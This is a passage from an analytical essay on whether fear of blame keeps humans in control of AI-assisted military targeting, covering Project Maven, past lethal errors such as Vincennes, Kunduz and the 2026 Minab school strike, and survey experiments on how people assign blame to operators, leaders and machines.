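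This is unusually direct evidence that a wish to avoid responsibility shaped how officials described their part in a strike. Ukrainians made the final decision, which helped the United States keep its distance. The United States was worried about being held responsible by the Russian government, rather than by a court or voters. The arrangement also gave Ukraine's officers a real power to refuse, although it is unclear how much they could check on a day with 267 proposals.

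An officer described to Manson how he agreed with Maven's algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He was confirming the software's conclusions, not necessarily authorising strikes. But accepting conclusions this quickly can mislead lawyers or commanders later on, because they may assume that an analyst has carefully checked each one.

Software can also affect who dies even when a commander makes the decision. During the 2019 American raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's arm, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The commander could have held fire, but without Maven he might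 never have had to consider the vehicle.

Maven was used on a much larger scale in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

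Striking 1,000 targets in a day means striking one about every 86 seconds. Over the first month, the average was one every three minutes and twenty seconds. These rates don't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because planners can vet a missile base weeks before a war and many people can review targets at the same time. If each review took an hour, 42 people working in parallel around the clock could keep up with a strike every 86 seconds. Five people would have about seven minutes for each target.

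Vetting targets in advance has its own dangers, because a building's use can change after an analyst checks it. Officials have attributed the Minab school strike partly to outdated intelligence. Advance vetting also can't help with targets that appear during the war, such as a missile launcher that has just moved. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery, quoted by The Innovator, said the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and the turnaround for the next strike might be under four hours. He added that a human was still in the loop, but AI was doing work that used to take days.

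Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told Newsweek that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review intelligence, and that mistakes would follow. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, was more worried about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a human or a machine decides. He said militaries rarely ask for features that would help AI tools prevent civilian harm. If commanders expected serious blame for such harm, they would have good reason to ask for these features.

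People thus kept a formal role in Maven, but it's impossible to say how many of them could have changed the outcome. It's also unclear whether fear of blame will keep them in that role. General Chris Donahue, who expanded Maven's use in Ukraine, told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated" and that America's adversaries would force the change.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

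In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. Manson reports that Maven reached a base there in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. They count strikes attributed to American forces and the minimum number of civilians reported killed. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

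| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

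Maven might have contributed to both changes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either policy could have increased the number of strikes and made each one more dangerous to civilians, even without AI.

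The comparison also lacks a record of which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon has kept that secret. Some may not have used it. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia first found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after they began using it, he says, more than half of its detections were wrong. There is also no similar conflict without Maven to compare against. The study can't establish that Maven caused additional deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The figures are compatible with his narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm.

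The choice of Somalia may be better evidence about accountability than the death toll is. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot who served there said "it seemed like no one was paying attention." He recalled fewer conditions for a strike than in Afghanistan, and almost no quality control.

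If officials chose Somalia because mistakes there would attract less attention, accountability pressure influenced where the military tried unreliable software. That pressure may have protected Afghans more than Somalis. But the military also had another reason to start in Somalia, since engineers had trained the first algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

### Comparing the systems

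The judgments below are about whether a person could affect who or what a weapon hit, and why people had the role they did.

| System | What people decided | How real their control was | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, and Patriot in automatic mode | When to switch it on and whether to stop it | Strong beforehand, weak during an attack | Speed |
| Harpy | Where and when to launch | Strong beforehand, none afterwards | A distinctive, brief signal |
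| Drones that follow a marked target | The target | Strong until the link fails | Jamming |
| Drones in the Bakhmut test | The area | Unclear without knowing who had watched the field | Military advantage |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | The type of target | Weak after launch | Jamming |
| Lavender | Approval of each target | Mostly nominal, if the sources are right | Demand for targets |
| Gospel | Approval of each strike, according to Israel | Unknown | Unknown |
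| Maven in Ukraine | Americans proposed targets and Ukrainians decided | Probably real, but hard to exercise on busy days | Wish to avoid responsibility for fighting Russia |
| Maven in Iran | Approval of strikes | Unknown | Speed, with law and unreliable software possibly keeping people involved |

If accountability pressure keeps humans in control, they should stay involved in a decision even after machines become better at making it. Missile interception is the clearest case here of a task that machines do better, and armed forces readily gave up approving each shot. But this is a weak test, because destroying a missile seldom leads to blame. Software that picks out people as targets has not clearly outperformed careful human analysts, so officers may review its proposals mainly because it makes mistakes rather than because of accountability pressure.

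Secrecy prevents firmer judgments about the newest systems. In February 2024, a US Central Command official said that Maven had helped identify targets in a series of strikes in Iraq. Airwars calls this the American military's first such public statement about individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes him as the first civilian killed in strikes that the United States acknowledged carrying out with AI. Many other civilians may have been killed in earlier strikes that used AI, but nobody outside the military can check.

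Democrats in Congress have asked whether people reviewed AI-selected targets in Iran, and at what point, according to TechFinitive's *Is the military’s use of AI to blame for civilian casualties*. Confirmation that people reviewed the targets would show only that officers had a formal role. The military could help show whether they had real control by publishing average review times and the share of proposals that officers rejected, which it could do without revealing any targets.

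## Who was held responsible after lethal errors

Officers can judge how likely they are to be blamed for an error partly from what happened to colleagues. This section therefore compares six past errors by asking what the machine did, what people did, who faced punishment, and whether human control became tighter afterwards. Three of the cases involved little automation and show how much blame people faced when little could be blamed on a machine.

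### An airliner and two allied jets

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly tracked the airliner as a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian identification code. But the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, mistook it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards them. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide and authorised the missiles. Later analysts have argued that Aegis added to the confusion by reassigning the airliner's original track number to another aircraft that was descending.

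The Navy's investigators concluded that stress had led crew members to fit the data to the attack they expected. They recommended a letter of censure for one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The Navy also paid for research into how crews make decisions under stress and how better displays could help them.

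Just over a year before the shootdown, the Navy had relieved the captain of the USS Stark, whose crew failed to defend the ship against an Iraqi jet. A captain who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that holding fire was riskier for his career than firing.

Two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq began with an error by the Patriot air-defence system. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, that the jet's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it more information. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Its crew readied the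 launchers while the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired, killing the pilot.

Neither country announced any punishment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". It called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, was still arguing in 2017 that the training was inadequate. Shooting down its own side's aircraft gave the Army a strong military reason to fix the problem, and fear of a trial had little to do with the call for more human control.

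### A hospital, a car and an aid convoy

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The charity had sent the military the hospital's coordinates days earlier, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of sites they must not attack. They were looking for a building the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres away, and picked out the hospital because it seemed to match the description. When the aircraft returned to its planned orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the description instead.

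The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It suspended one officer from command and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. Nobody faced criminal charges, because the investigators treated the attack as unintentional and therefore not a war crime. A reprimand can still end an officer's chances of promotion. The command also retrained thousands of personnel and required crews to load key information into aircraft systems before flying.

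Six years later, on 29 August 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing a bomb attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American charity, and the supposed explosives were probably water containers. People flew the drone, interpreted the video and ordered the strike. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, so those involved had good reason to fear missing another attack.

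The military at first called the strike "righteous" and admitted the mistake only after journalists had identified Ahmadi. An Air Force review found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish no one. In 2022, however, he adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with specialist staff and more analysis before strikes.

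The Israeli military acted much faster after its drones hit three vehicles of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza on 1 April 2024. The strikes killed seven aid workers, six of whom held foreign passports. The charity had agreed its route with the military, but this information had not reached the people directing the attack. They thought gunmen had joined the convoy, and the drone's camera could not pick out the charity's logos at night. Within four days, the military dismissed two officers, reprimanded three commanders and promised better coordination with aid groups. It did not bring criminal charges at that time.

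### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Teachers had just begun to send the children home because of the war. Airwars (2026) collected accounts from parents who said they had half an hour or less between the school's first call and the strike. A surviving teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The second missile hit a prayer room where some of the children who survived the first had taken shelter.

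Early Iranian reports gave a death toll of 168. In April the county prosecutor lowered it to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. Airwars checked names against independent sources and lists between 157 and 168 civilians killed, including at least 123 children. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran appears to have used a figure close to the prosecutor's. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission attributed at least 178 deaths to the Minab strike and another strike in the city of Lamerd. Of these, 22 were in Lamerd, which leaves 156 in Minab.

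The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and its building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show a wall separated the two by 2016. The school's website showed photographs of its pupils, and playground markings were visible from above. Munitions experts identified fragments found there as parts of a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the United States has and Israel is not known to have. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 structures in the base, which makes a stray missile an unlikely explanation.

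### What officials have admitted

American officials have said little on the record. In April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a congressional committee that the strike on the school "remains under investigation". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which is running the war, told the same committee that the reported strike "correlated with a US strike". He did not accept responsibility, and described the site as an active Revolutionary Guard base. President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school. By July he called an American mistake or old intelligence "possible", but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

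Everything else about how the mistake happened comes from unnamed officials. In March, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, people who knew of a preliminary military inquiry said it had found the United States responsible. They said officers at Central Command had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The base belonged to Iran's navy, and the agency had paid more attention to the country's missiles.

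In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that information about possible targets was badly out of date. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets at the start of the war.

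If this is true, the case resembles Vincennes and Kunduz more than the Patriot shootdowns, because people had better information in their systems than they acted on. It would also weaken the excuse that there was no time, since the base had not moved and planners could have compared new satellite images with old ones before the war began.

The role of AI is unresolved. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI or other data-processing software was to blame. The military used the Maven targeting platform with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which helped to identify points of interest but did not create targets. Just Security reports that officials called an AI error unlikely, although investigators were still considering the possibility. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also relied on unnamed sources.

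These sources may be right, but human error and Maven could both have contributed. Even if Maven never chose the school, its speed could have helped commanders approve targets faster than analysts could recheck them. Officials who want to expand Maven also have a reason to blame an old database. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to release records of who or what nominated the building, which warnings appeared, and who dismissed them.

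### War crime, breach or mistake

On 17 September 2026, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and saw no evidence that anyone was using it for military purposes. They considered the American failure to update the target database and verify the building more than negligence. In their view, the United States struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports.

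Criminal responsibility depends mainly on awareness, because an honest mistake like the one in Heller's ambulance example is usually not a war crime, whereas recklessness sometimes is. The reported warnings matter because a commander who never learned that the data were old made a mistake, while one who saw a warning and dismissed it accepted a risk. His lawyer could answer that a warning about old data is no indication that children are present, especially if the same warning appeared on hundreds of targets.

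The warnings may also make it harder for people to escape blame. If a program records each alert and override, prosecutors may have better evidence of what a commander knew than any witness could give.

Other lawyers reached a more limited conclusion sooner. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) argues that the attack almost certainly broke the duty to take precautions, which includes checking that a target is military. The United States has not joined the treaty that sets out this duty but accepts that the duty binds it. Proportionality, which weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, is not at issue because the attackers did not know they were hitting civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure of precaution. Lawfare adds that calling the strike a mistake does not excuse it if American forces failed to keep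 their no-strike lists current.

A failure to take precautions makes the state responsible, but it does not automatically make anyone a criminal. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) set out questions for the Pentagon's investigators. Iran's decision to put a school next to a military base also raises questions, but it did not remove the American duty to check.

A trial is unlikely even if the UN mission is right. Its report is not legally binding, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court would require. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. The White House dismissed the mission's parent body as a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. An American court martial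 could still try an officer for dereliction of duty, which covers negligence and does not require proof of a war crime, but the military itself would have to bring the case.

### What has followed for individuals and for policy

By mid-September the Pentagon had not published its findings or announced any discipline, though it may have disciplined people privately. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it. Cohen, citing unnamed sources, reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that only a handful of officers could see what the service members involved had told investigators, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from it.

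The same sources said military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. One recalled that such a review of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims of success and angered the White House. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job. A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the independent investigation replaced the usual review and took so long because the failures went back years and involved many people.

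Both explanations suggest that accountability worked poorly. If leaders held back the review to avoid embarrassment, fear of blame made them hide information rather than take more care. If the failures are spread over years and several agencies, each person can blame another, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. Central Command also controls the findings about its own strike. Some two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress in July. But Congress can do little to hold anyone responsible if it cannot see the evidence.

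The Pentagon had already weakened its protections for civilians before the war. In 2025 it ended the programme that Austin had set up after the Kabul strike (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force, broadened the categories of permitted targets and fired inspectors general. They thought the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That is plausible for Minab, since the programme's staff would have mapped where civilians were, but nobody can show that they would have noticed this school.

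The Minab strike did not stop the expansion of targeting software. Soon afterwards, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported an internal plan to make Maven a permanent programme with secure funding across the armed forces. The record-keeping rules in the Senate committee's draft defence act could tighten control, but they concern autonomous weapons and might not cover software that helps people plan strikes.

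### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the machine did | What people did | Who faced punishment | Human control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly, but may have confused the crew with a reused track number | Misread the data and fired | Nobody | Research on displays and decisions under stress |
| Patriot, 2003 | Mistook two allied jets for missiles | Trusted the system, or readied launchers in automatic mode | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Advisers urged more operator control, but training lagged |
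| Kunduz, 2015 | Pointed to the right building once back in orbit | Relied on a description and attacked a hospital | 16 people, none criminally | Retraining, and better data on board |
| Kabul, 2021 | Supplied video | Mistook an aid worker for a bomber | Nobody | A new programme on civilian harm, scrapped in 2025 |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Supplied video that did not show the logos | Took aid workers for gunmen and did not pass on their route | Two officers dismissed, three commanders reprimanded | Promises of better coordination |
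| Minab, 2026 | Unresolved, though software reportedly warned of old data | Reportedly used old data and bypassed warnings | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | No tightening announced |

In the table, commanders punished someone in two of the three cases with little automation and in neither of the two older cases where an automated system was central. This pattern fits the idea that automation protects people from punishment, but it could easily be chance. If two of these five cases had been picked at random for punishment, both would have come from the three with little automation 30% of the time.

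The cases all became famous and all involved the United States or Israel, where journalists and legislators could press for answers, so they are not a random sample. They leave out errors that nobody investigated, as well as Russian and Chinese ones. The cases also differ in ways that may matter more than automation. Both attacks that led to punishment hit well-known international charities, which could publicise what had happened and ask foreign governments for support. That explanation is incomplete, though, because the driver in Kabul also worked for a charity and nobody was punished for that strike.

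A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Kabul shows that people can escape punishment even with no machine to blame, so impunity doesn't depend on removing humans. Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns and Kabul show that a military can improve its procedures without punishing anyone. A pure moral crumple zone would require the lowest-ranking operator to take all the blame, which didn't happen in any of the six cases. Militaries investigate their own members and may protect them, partly because soldiers who expect to become scapegoats will hesitate to fire.

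### Errors that never happened

Defenders of deterrence can object that disasters are the wrong evidence for judging it, because when a commander calls off a strike for fear of having to explain it to an inquiry, there are no victims and probably no public record.

Public anger over civilian deaths apparently saved lives in Afghanistan, though nobody was tried. After American air strikes killed scores of civilians in the village of Granai in May 2009, General Stanley McChrystal restricted attacks on homes. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 359 civilian deaths from air attacks in 2009 and 171 in 2010, even though more foreign troops were fighting there in 2010. But McChrystal's stated reason was that killing civilians would lose the war, and that reason would have applied even if nobody had feared for their career.

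Any errors that were avoided do not explain why the known ones so rarely led to punishment. Officers might still feel accountability pressure because they fear the investigation itself or being denied promotion without a reason. They might also fear knowing that they killed children, but that is not accountability pressure.

Punishing someone does not guarantee more care either. Less than a year after the World Central Kitchen dismissals, Israeli troops near Rafah killed 15 medics and rescue workers, and the army dismissed another officer. The earlier dismissals were not enough to prevent these deaths, though they may still have deterred some people.

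## Surveys of whom the public and soldiers blame

Past errors seldom led to serious punishment, but a leader may still fear how the public would react to the next one, especially if a machine chose the target. Survey experiments can test whether that fear is reasonable. Researchers write versions of a short story about a harmful decision that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a program made the decision. They assign each participant a version at random, so any clear difference in answers between the groups probably comes from that detail.

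### Blame for leaders and operators

The political scientist James Igoe Walsh reported an early experiment of this kind in *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015). He expected people to adapt their ideas of responsibility to the new technology, and the results were consistent with this. When autonomous weapons were involved, participants still held political and military leaders responsible, but also the weapons' designers and programmers. If voters think like this, a minister can't escape blame by letting a weapon choose its own targets, though he may share it with the people who designed and programmed the weapon.

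*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports an experiment based on Sparrow's bomber example, with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". All participants then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

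People held the general more responsible when he sent the machine than when he sent a human pilot. The difference was 0.65 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium-sized, and it was similar in all three countries. People held the machine 0.89 standard deviations less responsible than the human pilot. The average rating for pilot and general together hardly changed, so responsibility seems to have moved from the pilot to the general.

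This is the most direct evidence here that leaders have reason to fear blame for a machine's decision. But Kneer and Christen tested only one story, about a deliberate war crime, and most real cases involve mistakes. Participants also assigned less responsibility to the general who sent the machine than to a human pilot. Kneer and Christen cite a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues, in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to machines than by delegating to people. People may therefore hold a leader responsible for a machine's decision but punish him less than if he had delegated to a person.

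*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. The experiments varied how much of the work the machine did and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for a drone operator after a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Their trust in the system's reliability barely changed, but their interpersonal trust fell.

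So a moral crumple zone may not work well if the public knows how little the operator controlled. A minister who says only that "a human approved the strike" may get more protection than one who admits that the human had five seconds to decide. However, Zwald and colleagues measured blame for the operator, so their result doesn't show how much of the blame the operator avoids would fall on the minister.

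People who blame a machine also don't necessarily blame humans less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants, who heavily blamed both the designers and the users of harmful AI systems. Whether they also blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. A leader therefore can't assume that anger at the software reduces anger at him by the same amount.

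### What a leader gains by keeping an operator

Research on cars gives a better idea of how people assign blame when a human and a machine share control. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some cars had one driver. Others had a main driver and a backup who could override the main driver's decisions, and either of them could be a human or a machine. The researchers combined participants' ratings of blame and causal responsibility into a single score, and also combined the scores for the car and its manufacturer.

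In one type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup driver swerved into a pedestrian. People blamed the backup driver about equally whether it was a machine or a human. In the second of three experiments, the machine's blame score was about 78 and the human's was about 83.

In the other type, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both were at fault. The table gives the results from the same experiment. The scores for humans, like the two above, are derived from the study's regression.

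| Who was driving | Blame for the machine and its maker | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 75.6 | No human driver |
| Machine, with a human backup | 59.5 | 70.2 |
| Human, with a machine backup | 48.5 | 72.8 |

Adding a human backup reduced blame for the machine and its maker by 16 points, although the machine made the same mistake. In the first experiment, which had 786 participants, people also blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human. The difference between humans and machines disappeared in the third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

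This gives leaders a reason to keep an operator, even one with little control. If the operator has to approve targets, approving a wrong one makes the mistake the operator's as well as the machine's. The benefit disappears if the machine overrides the operator's correct decision.

The benefit may also be too small to matter. In the invented model of a blame-avoiding official, an operator's signature cut the official's share of the blame by two-thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3. In the car experiment, a human backup cut blame for the machine's side by only about a fifth. If the official's share fell by the same proportion, to about 0.71, the signature would spare him 0.77 units of blame, but he would give up 1 unit in speed and wages. Full autonomy would then be better for him than nominal approval. A minister's position differs from a carmaker's, but the calculation shows that an official's choice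 can depend on how much blame the operator absorbs.

Other studies of cars suggest that people may blame machines and the organisations behind them more than Awad found. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts Awad's result with one by Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire-service staff, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, whose participants held both manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car was autonomous than when a human was driving. The result for the government is more relevant to a defence minister, who also neither builds nor operates the machine.

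### Blame for refusing to fire

To protect civilians, an operator must sometimes refuse to attack, and the public may blame the operator for that too. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used the plot of a film about a drone strike. Commanders have approved a missile attack on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the missile might also kill a child. A human pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

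In the first experiment, with 720 people, participants blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike (by 0.28 standard deviations) and less for launching it (by 0.16). These small differences appeared again in a second experiment, but not clearly in a third, which presented the drone as less autonomous. The researchers excluded everyone who rejected the idea of a machine making moral decisions, which was half of those who read about the drone. In the later experiments, an overwhelming majority of participants thought the strike should go ahead, whoever made the decision.

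Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of the chain of command, and so as less justified in going against a decision commanders have approved. When the story gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, though this drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, a commander who wants an operator to have meaningful control should say publicly that the operator may refuse. Otherwise the operator, much like the captain of the Stark, has more to fear from holding fire than from firing.

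### Why people oppose autonomous weapons

Leaders might also keep humans involved because voters dislike autonomous weapons even before anything goes wrong. In 2013 Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of Americans opposed them. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) tested three possible reasons for this opposition: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody can be held responsible for those mistakes, and that being killed by a machine violates human dignity.

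In one survey, 999 Americans were asked to imagine a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would choose the target, or with an autonomous one. Participants said which they preferred. Different groups received different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

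Only 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone when they had no figures for the risk of killing civilians by mistake. That rose to roughly 13% when they were told that the two drones were equally risky, and to about 60% when they were told that the remote-controlled drone was modestly riskier. Telling them that it was much riskier added little, and about a third still wanted the human pilot.

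The prospect of accountability made no clear difference to whether people would choose the autonomous drone. People who read that the drones were equally risky were no more willing to choose the autonomous one when they also read that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no more likely than other respondents to oppose using it.

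Participants may have assumed that someone would answer for the deaths anyway, or doubted the promise that officers would. But they also rarely mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice in their own words. In a 2020 Ipsos poll, by contrast, 53% of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. Many people seem to accept this argument when a pollster suggests it but not to think of it themselves.

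Dignity mattered somewhat more. Rosendorf and colleagues questioned 836 of the participants again a month later and found that those who cared more about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone. Many still accepted it if it was less likely to kill civilians by mistake.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises a later experiment that the three researchers and Anja Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which answers the objection that having Boko Haram as the enemy made the autonomous drone look unusually acceptable. Chinese participants were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

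If accountability keeps humans in control, people should want a human to decide even after machines become more accurate. About a third of Americans in the experiment did, but most dropped that preference when the machine was modestly less risky. An army that could show its autonomous drones made fewer mistakes might face public pressure to use them.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). In every country, the lowest-rated use was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Participants rated AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests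 ways to attack as more appropriate.

The public may be satisfied with a formal human role, since the questions about targeting software didn't mention how much time anyone would have to check its suggestions. The survey took place in January 2026, before the war in Iran and the Minab school strike, and it measured what people considered appropriate, not whom they would blame.

### What service members trust

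Officers might resist automation if they expected to be blamed for a machine's mistakes, but surveys of service members have mostly asked about trust. Carpenter reports in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that a majority of military personnel in her 2013 survey opposed autonomous weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed Americans who direct air support for ground troops. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, they found that soldiers preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when troops were under fire, though drone operators disputed this. A remote-controlled drone also has a human pilot, so those soldiers seem to have wanted more than someone to blame.

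In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer judged nine imaginary AI systems that differed in nine ways, including precision, autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the rules that governed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more if humans kept some control, if its purpose was not lethal, and if international rules applied.

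Lushenko suggests that international rules might appeal to officers partly because they spread accountability for civilian deaths. If he is right, some officers want rules that protect them from blame, and such rules wouldn't necessarily give anyone more control. But he didn't test this explanation, and officers could also favour international rules because they expect the rules to make AI safer. The survey was about AI that advises on strategy in a major war, so officers might answer differently about a drone that attacks by itself.

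### From survey answers to votes, careers and purchases

People seem to blame leaders about as much when a machine decides as when a human does, or somewhat more. Walsh's results suggest that leaders keep their share of the blame, and Kneer and Christen's suggest that their share grows. That gives a leader a moderate reason to keep a person involved in the decision, but not necessarily to give that person control. A better test would describe the same civilian deaths to every respondent, vary how long an operator had to review the target, and ask what should happen to the minister.

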